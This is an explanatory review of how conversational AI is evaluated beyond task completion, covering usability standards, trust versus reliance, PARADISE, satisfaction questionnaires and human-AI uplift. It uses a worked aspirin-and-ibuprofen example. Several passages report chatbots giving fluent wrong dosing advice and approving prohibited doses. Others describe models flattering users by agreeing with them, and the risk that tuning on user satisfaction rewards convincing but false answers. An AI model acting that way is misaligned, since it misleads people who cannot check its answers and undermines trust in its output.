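# Measuring Usability and User Reliance in Conversational AI Beyond Task Completion

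## What do usability, trust and reliance mean when the product is a conversation?

Conversational AI is software that people use by writing or speaking to it in ordinary language. Most of it now runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to generate new text. Researchers in human-computer interaction, dialogue systems and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) often evaluate such software by task success, meaning whether the exchange produced the required result under a fixed standard. They also measure outcomes for users, such as what they understood, whether they acted on the answer, and whether they noticed when it was wrong. An exchange can do well on task success and poorly on these other measures, or the reverse, even when the user asks a simple question about medicines.

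Suppose a man takes a low-dose aspirin every day to protect his heart, and asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. The accurate answer is a conditional yes. *Ibuprofen and Aspirin Taken Together* (2006), a notice to US consumers, allowed the combination but warned that ibuprofen can weaken aspirin's protective effect, so timing matters. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, ibuprofen interfered in single-dose trials when people took it within 30 minutes after an immediate-release aspirin, or within eight hours before one. The trials measured markers in the blood, not heart attacks. Harvard Health's *Take aspirin before ibuprofen, not after* gives the short version, which is to take the aspirin first.

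The exchange can then end in at least five ways:

- The chatbot gives the right answer and he understands it. He takes the aspirin at breakfast and the ibuprofen an hour later.
- The chatbot gives the right answer and he misreads it. He remembers "half an hour apart", takes the ibuprofen first and the aspirin thirty minutes later, well inside the eight-hour window.
- The chatbot gives the right answer and he rejects it. He doubts that a chatbot knows about medicines and swallows both tablets together.
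- The chatbot gives a wrong answer, a plain yes with no mention of timing, and he accepts it.
- The chatbot gives the same plain yes and he catches the error. The answer strikes him as too simple, so he asks a pharmacist.

A log that records only "question answered" would have the same entry for all five cases. A stricter evaluator, who checks the chatbot's text against the FDA's intervals, would pass every exchange that contained the right answer, including the one he misread and the one he ignored, but would fail the exchange that sent him to the pharmacist. Yet the aspirin works in only two of the five cases, the one where he understood the right answer and the one where he caught the wrong one.

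Wrong answers to questions like his are common enough to matter. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) put 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen to eight language models. The models answered 44.8% to 62.2% of the questions correctly, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 49.6%. They approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labelling rules prohibit. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total was within the daily limit, even though each dose was double the single-dose limit. Most of the eight models are small or old. The newest, GPT-5.6-terra, answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and approved 14.9% of the prohibited doses.

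Chatbots did much better in other tests. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports mean accuracy of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini on four patient questions about 20 cancer drugs. The man with the sore back needs both general facts and dosing advice, but models probably did worse on the dosing questions because they had to apply a rule to one person's tablets and timing, whereas the cancer drug questions asked for general facts about a drug, such as precautions.

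### The standard definition of usability

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines usability as how far particular users can reach particular goals with a system, product or service "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". This definition already covers more than task completion. It appears in part 11 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), which researchers usually cite as ISO 9241-11. ISO reviewed this edition and confirmed it as current in 2023.

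Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. Efficiency is the resources they use, such as time, effort and money, relative to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. The context of use consists of the users, their goals and tasks, the resources and the environment.

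ISO treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. The same chatbot may therefore be usable for a pharmacist, who would notice a missing interval, but much less usable for a customer who would not. ISO also distinguishes a goal, which is an intended outcome, from a task, which is a set of activities for reaching it. The man's task was to get an answer, and his goal was to ease his back pain without losing the protection of the aspirin. ISO judges effectiveness by the goal, so accepting the plain yes counts as ineffective use even though it completed the task. The yes was also quick and probably the answer he hoped for, which is a good reason to report effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately.

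One of the five outcomes, accepting a false answer, is hard to classify in this scheme. ISO defines "use error" as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected, and notes that users may be unaware of the error. Misreading the half-hour interval fits that definition well. But ISO excludes unexpected results caused by a system malfunction, and it is unclear whether a well-formed false sentence counts as one, since language models produce such sentences in normal operation. The terms "trust" and "reliance" describe this case better.

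### What open-ended conversation changes

Software with a fixed path is comparatively easy to evaluate. An online interaction checker might have two boxes and a button, so a researcher can list the correct steps in advance and count where people stray from them. Researchers cannot make such a list for a chatbot, because people word their questions as they like and leave things out. In one real question from the set that Kousar and colleagues assembled, a person asked about taking another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg had not worked well enough, but did not say when they had taken the first dose. A good reply would be to ask them. Of the 230 questions in the set, 42 either lacked a decisive fact or called for clinical judgement. GPT-5.6-terra recognised 78.6% of these and GPT-4o-mini 9.5%.

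*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains why this openness makes the older methods harder to apply. Earlier experiments typically gave people one recommendation to accept or reject. In a conversation, influence builds up over many turns, and there may be no single moment of decision. A response can also be partly right, and a user can adopt only part of it. The man, for example, might take the reassurance and skip the sentence about timing.

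Users' goals also change during a conversation. The FDA's intervals are for immediate-release aspirin, so if he mentions three turns later that his tablets have a special coating, he has changed the question. If he then asks which other painkiller would suit him, he is now choosing a medicine rather than checking a combination. A success standard that an evaluator wrote for his first question no longer covers what he wants.

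Errors are also hard to see. Language models state false things in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake this polish for reliability. They add that models tend to agree with users, which reinforces what users already believe. Users often cannot check an answer because they asked about something they did not know. Asking again is a poor test, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer. When Kousar and colleagues put each question to each model five times, GPT-5.6-terra repeated its most common verdict 93.6% of the time, far more often than it was right.

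### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The usual starting point for these terms is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a human factors review that long predates today's chatbots. It defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is a behavior. Trustworthiness is how well the automation can actually perform. In the medicine example, the man's trust is his expectation that the chatbot will help him, his reliance is taking the tablets as it advises, and the chatbot's trustworthiness is how well it handles such questions.

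Lee and See relate trust to reliance using a general psychological framework in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust, they write, "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or may feel confident enough to do the job by hand.

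Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities can lead to what Lee and See call misuse. When the navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust can lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

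Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See call resolution poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, and specificity low when people trust or distrust a whole system without distinguishing its functions. Low specificity is a particular problem for general-purpose assistants, because the same text box may produce a good letter and a bad dosing decision, and little in its appearance helps the user tell which is which.

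Trust and reliance don't always occur together. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone else may generally trust an adviser but reject a particular recommendation.

Recent data fit this account. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a trust questionnaire, which the researchers read as self-reported reliance, with how often participants followed the AI's recommendation. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to score lower on the questionnaire, and one of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". *From Trust to Appropriate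 Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Trust still helps explain behaviour, but researchers need to observe what people do as well as ask them about trust.

### Good and bad output, adopted or rejected

Whether reliance is good or bad depends on what the user relied on. In *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a talk on lessons from human-computer interaction, Liao classifies cases by both the quality of the output and the user's decision. The table below follows that scheme and adds the medicine example.

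| | User adopts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Good output | Appropriate reliance: he takes the aspirin first and waits, as the chatbot advised | Under-reliance: he dismisses correct advice and takes both tablets together |
| Bad output | Overreliance: he follows a plain yes that left out the timing | Appropriate non-reliance: he doubts the plain yes and asks a pharmacist |

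There is no separate cell for the misread answer. The man believes that he is following good advice and would tell an interviewer that he had accepted it, but he is not doing what it says. Only a separate check of what he understood would reveal the misreading.

The cells can also make the system look better than it is. If he has always taken his aspirin at breakfast and painkillers later in the day, he is counted in the cell for appropriate reliance although the chatbot changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues raise this objection to measures that record only whether the final decision agrees with the AI. They prefer a sequential protocol, in which the user decides alone, sees the advice and then decides again, and the formulas for appropriate reliance are based on that design.

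Researchers do not fully agree on what "appropriate" reliance means. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the case-by-case reading in the table as one common definition, but adds that the literature has not defined the term well. Some earlier work on automation looked at overall performance instead, so that a person who is right 50% of the time should always defer to a machine that is right 99% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues think the choice depends on the kind of error. If errors are random and undetectable, it is best to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. Judging each case makes sense when errors have a pattern that a person could learn to recognise. The interval missing from the plain yes is an error of this kind, at least for someone who knows that timing can matter with medicines.

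Liao points out that the table came from systems that sort cases into categories, where the correct answer is known and the user either accepts or rejects the system's answer. With a language model, people may adopt some of a text and edit the rest, or just take an idea from it. Whether the text is good also depends on who is judging it. A job seeker wants a persuasive cover letter, the employer wants a truthful one, and rival applicants care whether using a model to write it was fair.

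Ibrahim and colleagues propose to judge reliance in open-ended uses by its outcome, so overreliance would mean relying on the model and not getting the result one wanted. This definition can be used where there is no documented answer, but it makes the measure depend partly on luck. Someone who follows sound advice and still has a bad month would count as overreliant, while the measure would miss someone who follows the plain yes without visible harm. For questions with a documented answer, such as the one about aspirin, the table remains the better tool.

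These difficulties grow as people bring assistants more personal questions and longer jobs. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. It also cites earlier findings that people accept advice despite reservations about the system, and that they examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Long tasks also make the assistant's choices harder to see. If the man asks for a month's schedule of all his medicines around his work shifts, he receives one document containing dozens of choices, and adopting it means accepting some he never looked at.

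Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for cases of people relying on a system without adequately checking it. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of these cases rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. The figures cover all kinds of AI and include only reported incidents, so they are at least as consistent with growing use as with growing carelessness.

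Better models should make fewer mistakes, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining ones become harder to notice because the surrounding text is more convincing. The incident counts cannot settle this, since unnoticed errors rarely lead to reports. Testing it takes an experiment with seeded errors, which researchers deliberately place in the output so they know how many there are to find.

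## What do success scores and satisfaction ratings capture, and what do they miss?

Most evaluations of conversational AI score whether the task succeeded, ask users how satisfied they were, or do both, without deliberately introducing errors. Van Miltenburg, Krahmer and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of task-oriented dialogue systems and found that satisfaction, correctness, quality and efficiency were among the most common measures. It is less clear what to conclude when these scores disagree, or whether any of them would reveal that a user had believed a wrong answer.

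Success scores now often come from a language model used as a judge. In the benchmark *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests assistants that call software tools, the judge decides for each part of a request whether the user's need was fully resolved. A separate rubric grades the quality of the dialogue, and correctness makes up 30% of that grade. An answer counts as correct if it matches the evidence the tools returned, so an answer that repeats a mistake in that evidence would probably pass. Automatic scores can also differ from people's ratings, as they do on tau-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents.

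### How PARADISE combines success and effort

The problem of combining such scores is older than language models. In the 1990s, Danieli and Gerbino compared two telephone agents that gave out train times. Agent A confirmed each detail with an explicit question, while Agent B included the confirmation in its next question. Agent A completed more transactions, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and Danieli and Gerbino could not determine which difference mattered more. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed to settle such questions by finding which factors best predict users' satisfaction.

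The method starts with an attribute-value matrix, which lists the facts that the user and agent must exchange and the values each fact can take. In the train example, the facts are the departure city, the arrival city, whether the train leaves in the morning or evening, and the departure time. Each test scenario has a key with the correct values, such as Torino, Milano, evening, 8 p.m. After the dialogue, the evaluator compares the values that the user and agent exchanged with the key. The way they exchanged them doesn't matter at this stage, so the same matrix works for both agents.

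The next step turns the matches into a score for task success. A plain percentage would flatter easy tasks, because a guess between morning and evening is right half the time. Walker and colleagues therefore use kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of values that match the key, and P(E) is the proportion that would match by chance. Kappa is 0 when the values match no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they all match. To estimate P(E), the evaluator squares each value's share of all the values in the keys and adds up the squares.

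Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for 100 dialogues per agent, with four facts in each, or 400 values. Agent A gets 318 right, so P(A) is 0.795. Chance agreement, P(E), is 0.079, so kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777. Agent B gets 236 right, so its P(A) is 0.59 and its kappa is 0.555. Pooling the four facts makes chance agreement look small because it treats a city and a time of day as values the agent might confuse. For the departure city alone, P(E) rises to 0.265 and Agent A's kappa falls to 0.70.

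Costs are anything a designer would want less of, such as turns, waiting time or repair. In Walker and colleagues' sample dialogues, one for each agent, Agent A takes 23 utterances to find the evening train and Agent B takes 10. Ten of the 23 are repair, because Agent A misheard Torino as Trento. The method counts half an utterance of Agent B's dialogue as repair, because the user corrects the city and gives the time of day in one sentence, which is split between the two facts.

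Kappa and utterances are on different scales, so the method converts each measure to a z-score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Among 16 invented users, the mean was 38.6 utterances and the standard deviation was 18.9. The 23-utterance dialogue has a z-score of −0.83, and the 10-utterance dialogue has a z-score of −1.51.

Finally, each user rates their satisfaction, and a multiple linear regression finds the weights that best predict the ratings from success and costs. The general formula is:

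Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

N converts each measure to a z-score, the cᵢ are the costs, and α and the wᵢ are the weights. In the example, the regression gives weights of 0.40 for kappa and 0.78 for repair utterances, and together they account for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The total number of utterances drops out of the regression, partly because its correlation with repair utterances is 0.91.

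### Why neither number decides between the agents

Agent A has the higher kappa, the measure of task success, but Agent B's sample dialogue is shorter. The two measures cover different dialogues, since each kappa is based on 100 dialogues and each length on only one. Both sample dialogues end with the right train. A fair comparison needs task success, dialogue cost and satisfaction from the same users, so Walker and colleagues use data for 16 invented users.

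| Average over eight invented users | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction (ratings ran from 1 to 6) | 2 | 3.5 |

With the weights from the regression, Agent A scores −0.44 and Agent B 0.44. Agent A's higher success adds about 0.10 to its score, but its repairs subtract about 0.54. For Agent A to score higher than Agent B, the weight on success would have to be nearly three times the weight on repairs, and in this example it is about half. A traveller who will be stranded after the last train might well weigh success that heavily. Even on the invented data, the difference is only a trend (p < 0.07).

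The success score also misses some differences between dialogues. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that it treats a slow train and an express as equally good answers. It also covers only what the user and agent exchanged, not what the user remembered. A matrix for the aspirin question might list the type of aspirin, the order of the tablets and the interval between them. The man who received the right interval but misremembered it would still have a kappa of 1. And because repair counts only as a cost, a correction that fixes the answer makes the dialogue look worse on that measure, which is one reason researchers also study repair separately.

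Walker, Litman and colleagues note in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (1998) that task success is an objective measure only when the user's task is well defined, as in a controlled experiment. In the field, somebody usually has to judge whether users achieved their goals.

### What happened with real users

The PARADISE method gave less clear results on real data. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, applied it to a spoken weather service in two experiments, with 76 and 68 users. In both, a hidden person replaced the speech recognizer. That person also chose the responses in the first experiment, while software chose them in the second. Hajdinjak and Mihelič then predicted the part of user satisfaction that they thought reflected dialogue management.

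The two equations had no predictor in common. In the first experiment, the strongest predictor was how often the service had no data to offer. In the second, the predictors included kappa, how often the system checked earlier information, how much of the dialogue gave information, and how often users abandoned a request. After about 10% of the data were removed as outliers, the models explained 58% of the variation in overall satisfaction in the first experiment and 26% in the second, up from 44% and 18%. Weights from one system are therefore a poor guide to another, and Walker and colleagues themselves urged caution about generalising them.

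The satisfaction survey used with PARADISE has eight questions, none of which is about whether the information was right. The topics include whether the system was easy to understand (meaning the quality of the synthetic voice), whether it understood the user, how fast it replied and whether the user would use it regularly.

*PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to conversations between librarians and patrons. Even though both speakers were human, measures of success and cost alone predicted satisfaction poorly. Adding how often the speakers overlapped while talking about something other than the task, presumably a sign of rapport, improved the prediction.

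The link between effectiveness and satisfaction is weak for other kinds of software too. In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) obtained the raw data of 73 studies published between 2003 and 2005. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.164, so each explained less than 3% of the variation in the other. An earlier review by Nielsen and Levy looks more encouraging, since users preferred the interface they performed best with in about three-quarters of cases. The two findings are compatible because the better of two interfaces may usually have higher average performance and preference, even if one person's satisfaction is a poor predictor of their accuracy.

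### How the System Usability Scale works

Many chatbot studies measure satisfaction using a general questionnaire, the System Usability Scale (SUS). John Brooke created it in 1986 at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation to test office systems. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, and the researcher subtracts 1 from each of their ratings. The even-numbered statements are unfavourable, so the researcher subtracts each of their ratings from 5. Each statement then contributes 0 to 4 points, and multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

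Suppose the man with the sore back fills in the questionnaire after accepting the plain yes that left out the timing. His sheet might look like this:

| Statement, in short | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 1 | 4 |
| 3. Easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions well integrated | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
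| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 1 | 4 |
| 9. Felt very confident using it | 5 | 4 |
| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 1 | 4 |
| **Sum** | | **37** |

The score is 37 × 2.5 = 92.5. The average across many products is about 68, so the chatbot looks excellent.

None of the ten statements covers whether the output was correct or whether the user understood it. The sixth could reflect contradictory answers, but only if the user noticed them. The ninth, on confidence, is a poor fit for a system that can be wrong, because more confidence always raises the score. If the man had caught the error, he might have rated his confidence 2 instead of 5 and his wish to use the chatbot again 2 instead of 4. The score would fall to 80, even though catching the error is better for him.

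Researchers who want to know about trust usually add their own questions. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), 14 healthcare professionals compared single-request and conversational ways of querying clinical data in plain language. They completed the SUS and said which version satisfied them more and which version's results they trusted more. Thirteen were more satisfied with the conversational version, and ten trusted its results more. To find out whether the extra trust was deserved, researchers would have to check the results themselves.

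### What the chatbot questionnaires add

The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ), developed by Holmes and colleagues, is one of two newer questionnaires that deal with conversation directly. It has 16 statements, half of them unfavourable to the chatbot. They cover the chatbot's personality, how it introduces itself and explains its purpose, how easy it is to use, whether it understands the user, whether its responses are useful and relevant, and how it handles errors. The scoring resembles that of the System Usability Scale (SUS). Each item contributes 0 to 4 points, and the researcher converts the total out of 64 to a score out of 100.

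The CUQ items on understanding concern whether the chatbot understood the user, not whether the user understood the chatbot. The item on useful responses comes closest to measuring correctness, but a wrong answer can seem very useful to a user who believes it. The two items on error handling have the same weakness, because users can only rate how the chatbot handled errors they noticed.

*Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev, 2026) used the CUQ to evaluate an assistant that produces diagrams of business processes from written descriptions. Five experts who draw such diagrams for a living tried the assistant and gave it an average CUQ score of 67.2, just under the benchmark of 68. The average on a separate trust questionnaire was only 48.8%, and the item about reliability scored 1.8 out of 5. In discussion, the experts explained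 that diagrams of longer processes left parts out, and that a requested change could alter parts of the diagram they had wanted to keep.

Judged by its CUQ score alone, the tool would seem about average. The sample was only five experts from one organisation, who filled in the questionnaires after a long group discussion, so their answers were not independent. But the experts could tell a good diagram from a bad one, and they warned that people without their training would need better output because those users could not readily detect the errors. Such users might give the same tool a higher trust score because they missed its errors.

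BUS-11, the 11-item version of the BOT Usability Scale, covers how easy a chatbot is to find, the quality of its functions and conversation, privacy, and speed. It comes closer to measuring the two missing outcomes than the SUS or the CUQ because it includes one item on whether responses were easy to understand and another on whether they felt accurate. Both items record the user's impression, so a user who has misread a sentence can still sincerely report that it was easy to understand.

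*Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) shows that a chatbot can get high ratings even when most participants have trouble with part of it. Seven people tried a chatbot that recommends laptops and can explain its ranking. Their average rating was 4.36 out of 5, with the items on accessibility and privacy left out. Schott and colleagues also asked participants to think aloud, and found that four of the seven had trouble with the explanation of the ranking. The chatbot listed "penalties" for each laptop, and one participant asked, "why is the price penalty given as 34%?" Schott and colleagues rated this problem the most severe in the study. Among the items they report individually, the lowest-rated was whether the chatbot gave only the information needed (3.57), which hints at some dissatisfaction with the content but would not have identified the penalties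 as the problem.

### What people judge when they rate a conversation

Marconi, Longo and Cabitza (2026), in *Assessing Interaction Quality in Human–AI Dialogue*, reviewed 125 studies from 2017 to 2025 to find out what users' judgements of quality consist of. They describe three layers. The first is practical and covers ease of use, effectiveness at the task, and competence in conversation. The second is social and includes warmth, timing and the feeling of dealing with somebody. The third concerns accountability and inclusion, such as whether the system discloses its sources and limits, and whether it works for people with different languages and abilities.

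When an agent fails to help with the user's goal, its other qualities matter less, and a humanlike manner does not make up for poor performance. To that extent, satisfaction depends on success, at least as users see it.

Satisfaction ratings also depend on how the conversation went. Marconi and colleagues report that people may rate a conversation well despite an incomplete result if the agent was supportive or apologetic, and badly despite a complete one if getting there was frustrating. When a chatbot fails to understand a request, users rate it as more helpful if it admits this and offers a way forward than if it continues with a probable mistake. This is encouraging because the honest response also earns the better rating, but that depends on the user noticing that something went wrong.

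The review is better at identifying what affects satisfaction than at showing how much each factor matters. One person coded the studies, and Marconi and colleagues did not calculate average effects because the studies used such different measures. Readers can conclude that warmth affects satisfaction, but not how much it matters compared with accuracy.

### Programmers who agreed with wrong answers

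*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, SIGDIAL 2026) compared ratings and correctness for the same answers. Forty-nine programmers, eight of them in a pilot, used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to check whether a medical records system met 148 requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. These were "non-functional" requirements, which describe a property of the whole system, such as protecting the integrity of patient data, and are hard to test automatically.

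For each requirement, the assistant used a four-step scale from "satisfied" to "denied" to judge how fully the code met it, explained its reasoning, and identified the place in the code that supported its verdict. The programmers rated how much they agreed with the verdict, the reasoning, and the code location. Two experts had independently worked out their own answers and then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

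| Part of the answer | Programmers' agreement (out of 4) | Match with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 3.27 | F1 = 0.381 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | BERTScore F1 = 0.520 |
| Place in the code | 3.34 | F1 = 0.203 |

On the agreement scale, 3 means "agree". F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines precision, the share of the assistant's answers that were right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it found. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, so the figure for reasoning is not a rate of correct answers and cannot be compared directly with the other two.

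In one case, the requirement was that the system have procedures for creating passwords. The assistant pointed to a file for resetting passwords instead, and the programmer strongly agreed with the answer. The file exists and its name contains the right word, so a quick look would have seemed to confirm the answer.

The size of the gap is less certain than the table suggests. The F1 of 0.381 for the verdict counts confusing "satisfied" with "weakly satisfied" as an error, just like confusing "satisfied" with "denied", so it doesn't show how many verdicts were badly wrong. The F1 of 0.203 for the place in the code doesn't fit the precision of 0.151 and recall of 0.142 that Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also report, because averages that low should give an F1 of no more than about 0.147. Either figure is poor, yet the programmers agreed with this part of the answer more than any other.

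### Did being right make no difference to satisfaction?

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues then used PARADISE to find what predicted the programmers' satisfaction with the whole conversation. They started with 21 possible predictors and repeatedly removed the least significant one until the three that remained were all significant. Satisfaction was lower when the assistant's responses were longer (weight −0.583) and when it supplied information in more turns (−0.485), and higher when it took the initiative more often (0.422). Task success was not among the three, and the researchers conclude that being correct did not drive satisfaction.

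The regression is too small to support that. It used 21 predictors on 32 dialogues. The full model explained 73% of the variation in satisfaction, but 21 columns of random numbers would explain about 68% on average.

Task success was also the last predictor removed, with a p-value of 0.134. Given the sample size, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between success and satisfaction when the three remaining predictors are held constant, though its direction can't be determined from the p-value alone. Hornbæk and Law treat a correlation of about 0.3 as a medium effect. If the true effect were that large, a study with 32 dialogues would fail to detect it roughly two times in three. The result is compatible with anything from no effect to a fairly strong one.

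The variable also may not have measured correctness. Its values ran from 0.55 to 1.80, with a mean of 0.95. Neither kappa nor F1 can exceed 1, so it was not simply one of those, and its mean is very different from the low match with the experts. If the variable measured something closer to task completion, we can infer little from its removal about whether right answers pleased people more than wrong ones.

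The three surviving predictors need the same caution. The number of turns that supplied information was almost perfectly correlated with the total number of turns (0.981). The programmers may have disliked being flooded with information, as the researchers suggest, or disliked long conversations, or had long conversations because something was already going badly. A single dialogue contributed 12 of the 36 turns in which the assistant took the initiative, so it may have had a large influence on that result. The finding on response length has the strongest statistical support of the three and is plausible, though Marconi and colleagues found that shorter conversations do not improve people's ratings in every kind of task.

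In their ratings, the programmers agreed with answers that mostly did not match the experts'. That would remain true even if a larger study found that correct answers raise satisfaction somewhat.

### Why satisfaction makes a risky target

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against training an assistant to maximise their satisfaction formula, because they expect this would make wrong answers more convincing without making the assistant more accurate. Walker and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite in 1998, proposing to feed the performance function back to the agent so that it could learn from experience which behaviour pleased its users.

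The difference makes sense because the agents of 1998 read out email and train times over the telephone, and their typical failure was to mishear. A caller who asks for Torino and hears "Trento" knows at once that something is wrong, so dissatisfaction is evidence of errors. The programmer who strongly agreed with the wrong password file had no such signal. The 1998 formula could also include task success as a separate term, which would reward correct answers to some extent. The three-term formula of 2026 would reward a short, proactive answer equally whether it was true or false.

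The warning is a prediction, since the researchers did not train an assistant on the formula. It doesn't depend on the doubtful claim that correctness has no effect on satisfaction. Users often approve of wrong answers, so training on their approval would reward those answers too. Schott and colleagues link a related hazard, the tendency of models to agree with their users (sycophancy), to tuning on human feedback.

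### What satisfaction ratings are good for

Users are the best judges of some things, such as whether a conversation felt too long or whether they would rather have talked to a person. Such judgments can matter a great deal when success scores don't differ between systems. *Design and Evaluation of Epira* (2026) describes a chatbot that interviews people for contact tracing, which means finding out who may have caught an infection from whom. One version ran on a local model, Qwen2.5, and another on GPT-5.4 in the cloud. In the measles test, every interview in both versions reached the end, and the SUS scores were close, at 80.6 and 78.9.

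Responses to individual questions were more informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, users of the cloud version agreed more strongly that the interview was too long (3.89 versus 3.11) and that they had wanted to stop and talk to a human (2.78 versus 1.89). The answers varied widely, so these differences are suggestive at best. Still, they point designers to possible problems that a 100% completion rate doesn't reveal. They are also relevant to whether people would answer such questions in a real outbreak, when they could hang up.

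Ratings help predict whether people will come back. Marconi and colleagues found that satisfaction and perceived usefulness drive people's intention to keep using a system. An accurate chatbot that exhausts its users does little good, because they will stop using it or stop reading its answers carefully. The finding also means a pleasant but inaccurate chatbot may keep its users for a long time.

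A rating is better evidence of correctness when the person giving it can check the answer. The process experts could inspect a diagram and see what was missing, so their low trust pointed to real faults. The man who asked about aspirin could not check his answer this way, so a high rating from him would not show that he got the right interval, though a complaint would still be worth following up.

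## Why do people with a capable model often do worse than the model alone?

Researchers compare three scores on the same tasks: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. They need all three because a success score for one conversation does not show how the user would have done without the chatbot, or what the chatbot could have done with a full account of the problem. People with a model often do better than people without one but worse than the model alone, though in one large medical experiment the model did not help people.

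### Three scores and their differences

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes a simple notation for these comparisons:

Y = f(K, L)

Performance on the task is Y = f(K, L), where K is the model's budget in tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) and L is minutes of human time. The person alone performs at f(0, L), the model alone at f(K, 0), and the two together at f(K, L).

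On the high-school maths questions in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), for example, people alone answered 41% correctly, OpenAI's GPT-4o alone 85%, and people using GPT-4o 70%. The uplift, f(K, L) − f(0, L), measures what the model adds to the person and is 29 percentage points. The difference f(K, L) − f(K, 0) measures what the person adds to the model and is −15 points.

Researchers also compare the human–AI pair with whichever of the two does better alone, since working together helps only if the pair outperforms both. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses 74 studies in which pairs, on average, did not outperform the better of the two, and attributes this to study designs that neglected human learning.

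Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot needs to know the uplift, which is how much better people do with the chatbot than without it. Comparing users with the model alone helps locate failures, but this comparison is partly hypothetical because the model is given a complete description of the problem, which a user with a sore back would have to write himself.

### Medical advice for 1,298 people

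*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the medical conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. They were counted as correct on conditions if they named at least one from the doctors' list.

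The researchers randomly assigned participants to four arms. Participants in three arms used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each arm produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
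|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
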